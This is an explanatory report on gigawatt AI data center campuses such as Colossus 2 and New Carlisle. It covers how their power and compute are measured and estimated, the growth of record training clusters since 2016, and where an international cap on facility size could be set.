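# Gigawatt AI Campuses and Where a Cap on Facility Size Could Be Set

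## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and what would a size cap limit?

An AI campus is one or more data center buildings on a shared site that mainly house chips for artificial intelligence. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems, typically servers, storage devices and network equipment. Data centers predate the AI boom, and those in the United States used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. The AI campuses of 2026 are unusually large. A gigawatt campus can supply its computers with 1,000 megawatts (MW), or one gigawatt (GW), enough for a city like San Diego. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, two American sites had passed that mark by late 2026: Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (earlier xAI), and New Carlisle in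 Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI developer Anthropic.

Some advocates of international limits on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) want to include a facility cap, which would limit the size of any single site. What the cap would limit in practice depends on what the machines on a campus do and which unit the rule uses to count them.

### From chip to campus

The same AI chips can train a model or run a finished one to answer users' requests, which is called inference. In training, the chips process large amounts of data and adjust the billions of numerical weights that determine how the model behaves. A big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so developers prefer to have them close together on fast links. In inference, each request needs few chips, so operators can divide the work among many machines,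 and distance hardly matters. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes some ten seconds to write a thousand words.

The chips sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) and draws over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Tight packing speeds up communication between chips but concentrates their heat, and fans cannot remove it fast enough. Liquid coolant therefore flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers their heat to water. Chillers or evaporative cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air. Electricity comes from the grid through a substation,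 from gas turbines on or near the site, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

A network joins racks into a cluster, a set of chips that can work on one job. A campus can hold more than one cluster, and a cluster may span several campuses. For example, SpaceX's stock-market filing, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* entry, lists a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors on that site and a second of 110,000 of the newer GB300 model. In its database, Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. This definition works for a database, but a law would need a tighter one.

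### Power and computing capacity

IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone: servers, network and storage. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of the two at full capacity is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence from the site points to another value. The conversion is a multiplication:

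Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power needs 1,200 MW at the site boundary if its peak PUE is 1.2, and 1,400 MW if it is 1.4. Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, when two buildings were running, a ratio of about 1.4. A treaty that said only "one gigawatt" would leave unclear whether it limited IT power or power at the boundary. If it limited power at the boundary, the computers would get between 714 and 833 MW at these PUE values.

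Both measures describe capacity. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A capacity figure can refer to either operational capacity, which a site can use today, or end-state capacity, which it will have once the owner finishes every planned building. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* entry gives 1,037 MW of IT power for October 2026 and projects 1,925 MW for early 2028.

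Electrical capacity alone does not determine how much computation a site can perform. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures the total computation in a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. At its August 2026 size, Colossus 2 had a theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The whole site running at that peak would have needed about 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days, to train Grok 4. Chips in real training runs reach only part of their peak speed, and at half of it the training would take a little over five days.

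Sites use chips of different makes and generations, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI divides a site's peak speed by 1,979 trillion operations per second, the H100's rate with 8-bit numbers. (Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8 bits.) The best-known draft treaty on the subject, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, uses 16-bit numbers instead. *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format. The two methods give the same count for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A chip that runs no faster at 8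 bits counts for half as much under Epoch AI's method as under the treaty's, so a cap in H100e also has to name the number format.

Campuses that use the same amount of power can have different amounts of compute. In August 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents (H100e), or 0.85 kW each. Its later listing gives 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which is nearly the same ratio. New Carlisle needs about 50% more power for the same compute because Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips there. Two smaller sites widen the range of power per H100e: the older Memphis campus, listed in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* entry, and Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running list of revisions, has figures for Horinger from November 2026. The last two columns of the table come from dividing figures in the others.

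| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | kW per H100e | H100e in 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 | 1.18 million |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.23 | 0.81 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 | 0.79 million |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 | 0.48 million |

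A cap of 1,000 MW would allow an owner of recent Nvidia chips about two and a half times the computing capacity that it would allow Huawei. Computing capacity per megawatt also changes over time. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled in computing capacity every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI data centers* overview gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in IT power. Together, these rates imply that computing capacity per megawatt at the record sites doubles roughly every two years, though the two analyses do not cover quite the same period. A cap in megawatts would loosen at that pace unless the parties kept lowering it.

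### How outsiders estimate the size of a site

Few owners publish exact specifications. Directories compiled from permits, news and company announcements vary in completeness and accuracy, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as additional, independent evidence. Epoch AI combines all of these sources. To tell an AI data center from a warehouse, its analysts look for a combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

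They then count the cooling units, measure the fans, and estimate cooling capacity using a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Cooling capacity indicates IT power because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven towers, each with two fans that were 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate was 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

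Permits are also evidence. Operators normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and size of the generators they plan. The best evidence is a chip count from the company. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to cover the remaining IT equipment. At Colossus 2, the methods gave similar results. Satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the company's filing gives about 210 MW for the first cluster.

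New Carlisle is harder to assess because Amazon cools it with outside air, so the buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI relied instead on permits, a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running, and a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete.

Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site with a published estimate of 1,000 MW, that means about an 80% chance that the true value is between 710 and 1,400 MW. Where analysts could compare the cooling model with another reference value, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that value, but they had tuned the model on the same reference data, so this narrower range probably overstates its accuracy. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much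 larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which they rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

Compute estimates are even less certain, because they also depend on which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising its view of the chips there, but changed its estimate of the site's power by only 2 MW.

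Even with errors of this size, an outside observer could tell a gigawatt campus from a 300 MW one, but not whether a site was at 950 or 1,050 MW. A cap with a sharp threshold would therefore need declarations from owners or on-site inspectors. The available data are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find, which would be a bigger problem for a limit on a country's total compute than for a cap on facility size.

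### What a facility cap is for

The main purpose of a cap is to limit the largest training run a developer can carry out in one place. Epoch AI notes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. A cap directly limits only how fast a site can train. A site with 100,000 H100e, about what xAI used for Grok 4, could complete the Grok 4 training run in 29 days at theoretical peak or 58 days at half of it, and a site a tenth as large would take ten times as long. In practice, a cap also limits the size of runs because developers will not wait years for a model, particularly while the compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year.

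The cap's other purpose is to limit something that rivals can see. A gigawatt campus has large chillers and a substation, costs about $38 billion according to Epoch AI's model, and takes thousands of people to build, so a government could notice a new one without the owner's cooperation. Software, by contrast, doesn't show up in satellite images, and a few hundred chips fit in an ordinary room.

A cap could instead limit the computation used in each training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report that sets out MIRI's proposed treaty, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Colossus 2 at its August 2026 peak could perform 10²⁴ operations in under eight minutes, so compliance would depend almost entirely on how the chips were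 used, which inspectors would have to verify. A cap on facility size avoids the need for this verification but permits any training run that a facility within the limit can perform.

The MIRI draft also has a hardware threshold, but it is not a facility cap. It bars concentrations of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities, a level that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says should leave out most household and personal use. The draft would gather chips in monitored facilities, whereas a facility cap would keep them apart. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. It does not limit the size of facilities.

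A limit on a country's total compute would count all its sites together, so a government could still put its whole allowance on one campus. A facility cap alone would let it build as many permitted campuses as it could power. Unlike a construction moratorium, which stops new building at any size and doesn't affect running sites, a facility cap allows new sites below the size limit and may apply to existing ones above it.

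Developers may be able to get around a size cap by spreading one training run over several sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, extends over three states, so part of the hardware for this already exists. Large sites also serve ordinary users, so a cap meant to slow training could reduce the capacity for services that people already rely on.

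## How large were the biggest AI training clusters from 2016 to 2023?

Nvidia's largest known AI cluster in 2016 had about 1,000 chips and drew a third of a megawatt. By mid-2023, the largest known cluster in the world had about 38,000 chips and needed 40 MW. It belonged to the US government, as did the largest known cluster of 2019 and 2020, and both were used for scientific research. Companies also had large clusters, but they published few details about them, sometimes only years later.

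### The known clusters

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, name the leading system for each year from 2019. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led in June 2019 and June 2020, China's Sunway OceanLight in 2021, and Oak Ridge's Frontier in 2022 and 2023. The table adds the best-documented company clusters. It compares them at 16 bits, the usual number format for AI training in this period. With the H100's 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) in that format, the conversion is:

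H100e = number of chips × 16-bit TFLOP/s per chip ÷ 990

Summit, for example, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips at 125 TFLOP/s each, or 3,491 H100e in total. The table rounds all but the smallest entry to the nearest hundred. The power figures include cooling, except for SaturnV's.

| Date | Cluster and owner | Main use | Chips | TFLOP/s per chip | H100e | Power (MW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
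| 2016 | DGX SaturnV, Nvidia | In-house AI | 992 P100 | 21.2 | 21 | 0.35 | Disclosed |
| 2017 | Unnamed, Meta | AI research | 22,000 V100 | 125 | 2,800 | Unknown | Disclosed in 2022 |
| 2019 | Summit, US government | Science | 27,648 V100 | 125 | 3,500 | 13 | Disclosed |
| 2020 | Unnamed, Microsoft | OpenAI's models | 10,000, type undisclosed | 125 if V100 | 1,300 | Unknown | Count disclosed, type assumed |
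| 2021 | OceanLight, China | Science | 108,544 Sunway | 55 | 6,000 | Unknown | Estimated |
| 2022 | Frontier, US government | Science | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 383 | 14,600 | 40 | Disclosed |
| By early 2023 | GPT-4 cluster, Microsoft | OpenAI's GPT-4 | 20,000–25,000 A100 | 312 | 6,300–7,900 | 19–24 | Leaked, power calculated |
| May 2023 | Research SuperCluster, Meta | AI research | 16,000 A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 15 | Disclosed, power calculated |
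| 2023 | Eagle, Microsoft | Cloud computing | 14,400–14,900 H100 | 990 | 14,400–14,900 | Unknown | Inferred from performance |
| 2023 | Unnamed, Tesla | In-house AI | 10,000 H100 | 990 | 10,000 | 15 | Listed by Epoch AI, power estimated |

SaturnV's computing capacity rose about thirtyfold in a year, which shows how quickly a cluster could grow even then. TOP500's *NVIDIA Keeps AI Front and Center at SC16* describes 124 servers with eight P100 chips each, and Nvidia's slides, *The Making of DGX SATURNV*, give a measured draw of about 350 kW. In October 2017, NVIDIA (2017) put the cluster at 660 servers, with an expected 660,000 TFLOP/s, or about 670 H100e. The cluster then had 5.3 times as many servers, and its V100 chips were each 5.9 times as fast as the P100s.

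By then Meta had a cluster four times as large, with 22,000 V100s. Meta revealed it only in January 2022, when it "quietly detailed" the older system while announcing a new one (EnterpriseAI, *Facebook Parent Company Meta Builds Massive AI Supercomputer*, 2022). If all the chips were at one site, Meta had about 80% of Summit's computing capacity in 2017, and outsiders did not learn of it for about five years.

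Meta expected its new system, the Research SuperCluster, to become the world's fastest AI supercomputer when completed in mid-2022 (*Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster*, 2022). Meta announced its completion in May 2023 (Meta, 2023), by which time Frontier had nearly three times the cluster's capacity.

Microsoft disclosed in 2020 that its machine for OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores, but did not say which GPU model it used. The table assumes V100s, which made up over 90% of the computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data between 2019 and 2021. If the GPUs were faster than V100s, the cluster had more computing capacity than the table shows.

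The GPT-4 entry is the weakest. OpenAI kept the model's design secret, and Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described it using information gathered "from many sources". A month later, geohot (2023), in *A Really Big Computer*, reported 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, reported about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach that total, 25,000 chips would have had to run at 32 to 35% of their peak speed, and 20,000 chips at 40 to 44%. Both ranges are plausible, so the total doesn't show which chip count is right.

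No one published that cluster's power either. Pilz and colleagues estimate a cluster's power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power, by 2.03 to account for other hardware, and by the PUE. With 400 watts per A100 and their 2022 PUE of 1.17, 25,000 chips need about 24 MW. This may be too high, because the same method gives about 20 MW for Summit, which their own table lists at 13 MW, and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) has since lowered the multiplier to 1.82.

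Information on the first H100 clusters is also limited. Eagle's chip count in the table is its published 8-bit performance divided by that of one H100. The Tesla figures come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data. Amazon's cloud business announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023, but Pilz and colleagues left them out because Amazon did not say whether the chips were on one campus.

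Google is missing. It kept its AI chips, called TPUs, for internal use and published little about where it put them. Patel and Nishball report that Google's fast chip-to-chip network could join at most 8,960 TPUs into a group called a pod, but that Google also trained models across several pods over a slower network. Pod size therefore does not set an upper limit on the size of a site.

### How fast the clusters grew

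Pilz and colleagues collected data on 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it had AI chips on one contiguous campus and at least 1% of the performance of the largest known system at the time. They searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, which returned over 20,000 websites. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts, then checked about 2,500 candidates by hand. Other entries came from published lists, reports of training runs, and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

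The dataset covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2025. Coverage is very uneven across chip types and companies. The dataset includes 20 to 37% of all H100s but under 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's chips but none of Apple's. For about half of the 25 largest training runs, it includes a cluster that the developer used or could plausibly have used.

The researchers calculated growth rates for the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. They also calculated rates for the leading company-owned systems alone.

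| Growth per year, 2019 to March 2025 | All leading systems | Company-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Power | 2.0× | 2.2× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Performance per watt | 1.3× | 1.3× |

More chips and better chips contributed roughly equally to the growth, since 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.5, although companies relied somewhat more on buying additional chips. A limit on the number of chips would therefore have restrained only half of the growth. A limit on power would have restrained more, though performance per watt still doubled about every 28 months.

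The rate of 2.5 describes systems entering the top ten. The largest known system grew more slowly at first, by 4.2 times from Summit in June 2019 to Frontier in June 2023, or about 1.4 times a year. Summit was far ahead of most large systems of its time, and companies spent the next years catching up. By March 2025, the largest known system was xAI's Colossus, which was almost fourteen times as large as Frontier. A cap set at the record size would therefore have left most owners plenty of room to grow in 2019 and 2020, but much less once companies had caught up.

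### Why the early record is poor

Before researchers began to compile their own data, the main public list was the Top500, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993. Participation is voluntary, and companies had little reason to enter. They would have had to interrupt profitable work to run Linpack, a test of 64-bit arithmetic that is a poor measure of AI training performance, and competitors would have learned how much computing capacity they had. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions. Government laboratories were much more open, so their machines dominate the early record.

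Microsoft claimed in 2020 that its AI cluster would rank among the world's top five supercomputers, but nobody outside the company could check this. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI* noted that Microsoft had not formally submitted the cluster to the Top500. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) complained that the company would not reveal the full specifications.

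The dates are also uncertain, because Pilz and colleagues usually had to use the first public report as the starting date. They expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. They also found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and could not tell whether growth had paused afterwards or they had missed larger systems that followed.

Newer data is unlikely to fill the gap. Epoch AI has deprecated *GPU Clusters*, the online version of the dataset, in favour of the database of AI data centers. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, that database is likely to include the true record holders only from 2024.

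Clusters missing from the data could make the true maximum size larger than the known maximum, but not smaller. A government that had set a cap at the largest known size might therefore have found that some company was already above it.

### What a cap would have been in 2020 or 2023

A cap set in mid-2020 at the size of Summit would have been about 3,500 H100e and 13 MW of facility power. Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer from 2013, needed more power, 24 MW, although its older chips were too slow to put it in the top ten. A power limit that exempted every existing machine would therefore have had to be almost twice as high as Summit's.

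A cap based on Frontier in mid-2023 would have been about 14,600 H100e and 40 MW. If the parties had excluded scientific supercomputers and counted only clusters for training commercial models, the leaked GPT-4 figures would have put the cap at 6,300 to 7,900 H100e and roughly 19 to 24 MW. By the end of the year, one of Amazon's announced clusters could have raised it to 20,000 H100e, if that cluster was on a single campus. The 2023 cap could thus have varied by a factor of three, depending on which machines the parties counted and which reports they believed.

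Neither cap would have prevented GPT-4. At 40% of peak speed, a site at the 2020 limit of 3,500 H100e could complete a run of that size in about 180 days, roughly twice as long as OpenAI reportedly took, and a site at the 2023 limit of 14,600 H100e could do it in 43 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could do 23 such runs a month. The caps would have affected later models far more. At half of peak 8-bit speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take over four and a half years at the 2020 limit and 13 months at the 2023 limit.

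The choice of unit for a cap would have mattered within a few years. Epoch AI's estimate for Tesla implies 1.5 kW per chip, and at that rate 13 MW is enough for about 8,700 H100s. An owner who replaced V100s with H100s under a 2020 power cap could have had two and a half times Summit's computing capacity by 2023.

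## How did the largest sites reach a gigawatt between 2024 and 2026?

In mid-2023, the largest known AI cluster had the computing capacity of about 14,600 H100s. By September 2024, a single building in Memphis had 100,000 H100s, and by December 2026 the same owner's second Memphis site had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, about a hundred times the 2023 figure. Between the two Memphis sites, computing capacity grew about 15-fold while IT power grew about ninefold, from 139 MW to 1,246 MW, because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the cloud company Oracle were also building very large sites during this period, and the lead changed several times.

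### The record-holders

In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list of the largest single sites by computing capacity since August 2024. Its last two entries were projections at the time. The table's final column shows substantial later revisions to the entries.

| Date | Largest site in the June 2026 list | H100e | Since revised to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | |
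| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 419,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 419,000 |
| June 2026 | New Carlisle (projected) | 820,000 | 686,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (projected) | 1,100,000 | |

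Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) now puts that site, in New Albany, Ohio, at 419,000 H100e from January until late August 2026. New Carlisle had more throughout those months, so on the revised figures Meta never held the record. New Carlisle's increase to about 820,000 slipped from June to October, and by then Colossus 2 had passed a million. Fairwater Atlanta may have led briefly before Colossus 2's increase. The June list puts Fairwater Atlanta at 740,000 from 14 June, and Epoch AI now dates Colossus 2's increase to 1.112 million to 15 June, but satellite images cannot date these increases to the day.

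Epoch AI calculated its doubling time of seven months by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past records, which gives growth of 3.3 times a year. Between 2019 and 2023, the largest known system grew only about 1.4 times a year. The new rate is based on about ten data points, all uncertain. Epoch AI expects a record-holder's true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate 80% of the time, and the true date to be within three months.

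To see how much these errors matter, the analysts randomly altered the data 1,000 times, each time identifying the record-holders again and refitting the line. The estimated growth rate ranged from 2.3 times a year at the 5th percentile (doubling every ten months) to 5.1 times a year at the 95th (doubling every five months). Over two years, the largest site would become about 5 times as large at the low rate and 26 times as large at the high rate. Epoch AI calls this range illustrative, not a true confidence interval. It also doesn't account for large sites the analysts never found, and they think they have probably missed at least one record-holder.

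The revisions do not slow the trend. The same kind of fit without Prometheus, and with Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size, still gives growth of roughly 3.7 times a year. But a single entry can be very wrong. The June figure for Prometheus in May was 1.8 times the revised one, so a treaty that set its cap at the May 2026 record would have used a number that no site had reached.

### The ranking in late 2026

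Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first by operational IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene. A later Epoch AI ranking, which includes a step in capacity at Prometheus dated 30 November, puts Colossus 2 first.

| Site | IT power, 6 November (MW) | IT power, later ranking (MW) | H100e, later ranking |
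|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | 471 | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle drops to third by computing capacity because its Trainium2 chips need more power for the same compute. Each Trainium2 supplies about 0.6 H100e and needs about 0.8 kW of IT power, while each Nvidia GB200 processor at Colossus 2 supplies 2.5 H100e and needs about 2.2 kW. New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene but only four-fifths of its computing capacity.

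The 91 MW gap between the largest and second-largest sites on 6 November is well within the margin of error. A cap set at the size of the largest existing site would also have depended on the date, at 1,037 MW on 6 November and 1,246 MW about a month later.

The date on which a site first reached a gigawatt depends on whether IT power or facility power is counted. New Carlisle was probably the first to reach a gigawatt of IT power, around 19 October 2026. It probably reached a gigawatt of facility power in March, when 16 buildings with 910 MW of IT power would have needed about 1,090 MW at Epoch AI's default PUE for Amazon. The October date is uncertain because Epoch AI had no direct evidence that the last two buildings were running. Epoch AI assumed that their roofs were complete in January, added its usual five months for fitting out, and added four more because work on the cooling units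 was unfinished and the equipment still needed testing.

Meta's Hyperion does not belong in the ranking because Epoch AI's June list has it at zero on 1 December 2026. Some press reports list its 1,632 MW as live, but Epoch AI projects that capacity for 2028.

The five sites in the table have 28% of the 15.7 GW of IT power that Epoch AI tracks across 99 sites.

### Reused buildings in Memphis

The five best-documented sites took between four months and three and a half years from first visible work to first operation. The dates in the table are from Epoch AI.

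| Site | Chip owner | Users | Main chips | Work began | First operation | Months | IT power at first operation (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic since mid-2026 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | 35 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200, B300 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 239 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 398 |
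| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | 76 |

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was quickest because it started with existing buildings and brought its own power supply. Colossus 1 is in a former Electrolux building, where satellite images show a new road on 24 April 2024. Epoch AI dates the first 25,000 H100e to 11 August and the full 100,000 to 2 September, 131 days after the road appeared in the images. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, the first mobile generators arrived four months before the site started up. In May 2025, the site was getting 150 MW from the grid and had asked for another 150 MW. Its computers alone could by then use 278 MW, so its grid supply could not have run them all at full capacity.

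The company doubled the site to 200,000 chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s in July, which brought it to 276,000 H100e and 340 MW. In September, Epoch AI cut its estimate to 209,000 H100e because the company had removed some chillers to make way for cooling towers and had not yet connected a third substation. Epoch AI restored the higher figure in November. The chips had presumably stayed in the building, so a cap on operational capacity would have to specify whether idle chips count.

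Colossus 2 followed the same approach on a larger scale. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, dates the project to 7 March 2025, when xAI acquired a warehouse of a million square feet (about 93,000 square meters) in Memphis. Epoch AI saw land being cleared next to the building a week earlier. The first cluster's chillers were in place by September, but its gas turbines were not fully connected until October, when Epoch AI considers the cluster to have started operating. A second cluster started around April 2026, and an expansion in June roughly doubled the site to 946 MW. For these later phases, xAI added large arrays of dry coolers, fans that blow air over pipes of hot coolant. The project also includes a second converted warehouse just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

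The turbines are in Southaven too, at a former power plant that xAI bought from Duke Energy, and power lines carry the electricity to the data center buildings. Epoch AI suggests that the company may have chosen the Mississippi side to get approval faster. Skidmore, of the trade publication DataCenter Dynamics, reports that environmental and civil rights groups gave notice in February 2026 that they would sue over 27 turbines that allegedly had no permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator later permitted 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. Campaigners appealed and filed a federal lawsuit, and in November the state upheld the permit.

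Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports a total of 89 turbines on the campus with about 2.5 GW of capacity, twice what the company is allowed to run in the long term. The company must phase out the extra turbines by July 2027 under an agreement with Mississippi.

Batteries can cover a spike in demand or a short interruption, but they cannot replace a power plant. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026) that Tesla is to supply batteries with 3.3 gigawatt-hours of storage, which could run computers with 1,246 MW of IT power for a little over two and a half hours.

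The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public utility, announced at the start of December 2026 that it had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Musk said the connection would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". According to Skidmore, TVA confirmed neither that figure nor how much power was available immediately. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* dates Musk's statement to 30 November and gives the connection's voltage as 500,000 volts. It adds that the company still plans to use its gas plant as the main source of power. A grid connection doesn't add chips, so the announcement is not evidence of another gigawatt of IT power.

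The grid connection came more than a year after the first cluster started. By then the site had grown to roughly a gigawatt using its own power generation and batteries, so a government that relied on grid connections to control the size of AI sites would have acted too late.

### New buildings in Indiana, Texas and Ohio

Amazon and Oracle built on cleared land, one building or group of buildings at a time. At New Carlisle, Amazon cleared the first land in February 2024 and had seven buildings running by June 2025. Four more followed in December, another five in March 2026, and two in October. Each group started running while the next was still under construction. In May 2026, foundations were visible for some of the 14 more buildings Amazon plans to finish by 2028.

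Baxtel's *OpenAI* reports that the developer Crusoe built eight buildings in Abilene on land owned by Lancium and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI. The buildings are nearly identical, each with 103 MW of IT power. An existing 200 MW substation was enough for the first two, but the rest needed a new one-gigawatt substation. The site also has a gas power plant.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the first building to September 2025, the second to December, and the third and fourth to May 2026. The third and fourth looked complete from above in late March, but on 22 April Oracle said that only 200 MW was operational, which matches two buildings. In September, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI did not update its database until 28 October, so anyone relying on it had an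 outdated figure of 421 MW for seven weeks. Oracle has confirmed only 618 MW of the current 824 MW. The rest comes from the last two buildings, for which Oracle gave no date, so Epoch AI assumed that they would take as long to finish as the third had.

Meta housed some of the servers at Prometheus, its campus in New Albany, in weatherproof tents. The campus runs the full length of a business park and also includes ordinary data centers and buildings that belong to other companies. Work on the first buildings began in 2022, and six were running by January 2026. The tents went up much faster. Meta started clearing land for one group in June 2025, and the first five roofs there were complete by January 2026. But the tents depend on gas plants beside them, which took longer to build.

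On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents in the southern group, and the neighboring plant was operating 139 MW of its 200 MW of turbines. This suggested that about two-thirds of the group was running, so Epoch AI counted four tents as operational. Another 12 tents to the north looked complete but had no power. Based on the power plants' schedules, Epoch AI now dates the start of operations at the first six of those, and at the remaining two in the southern group, to 30 November. An inspector measuring operational capacity would have to check the electricity supply as well as the buildings.

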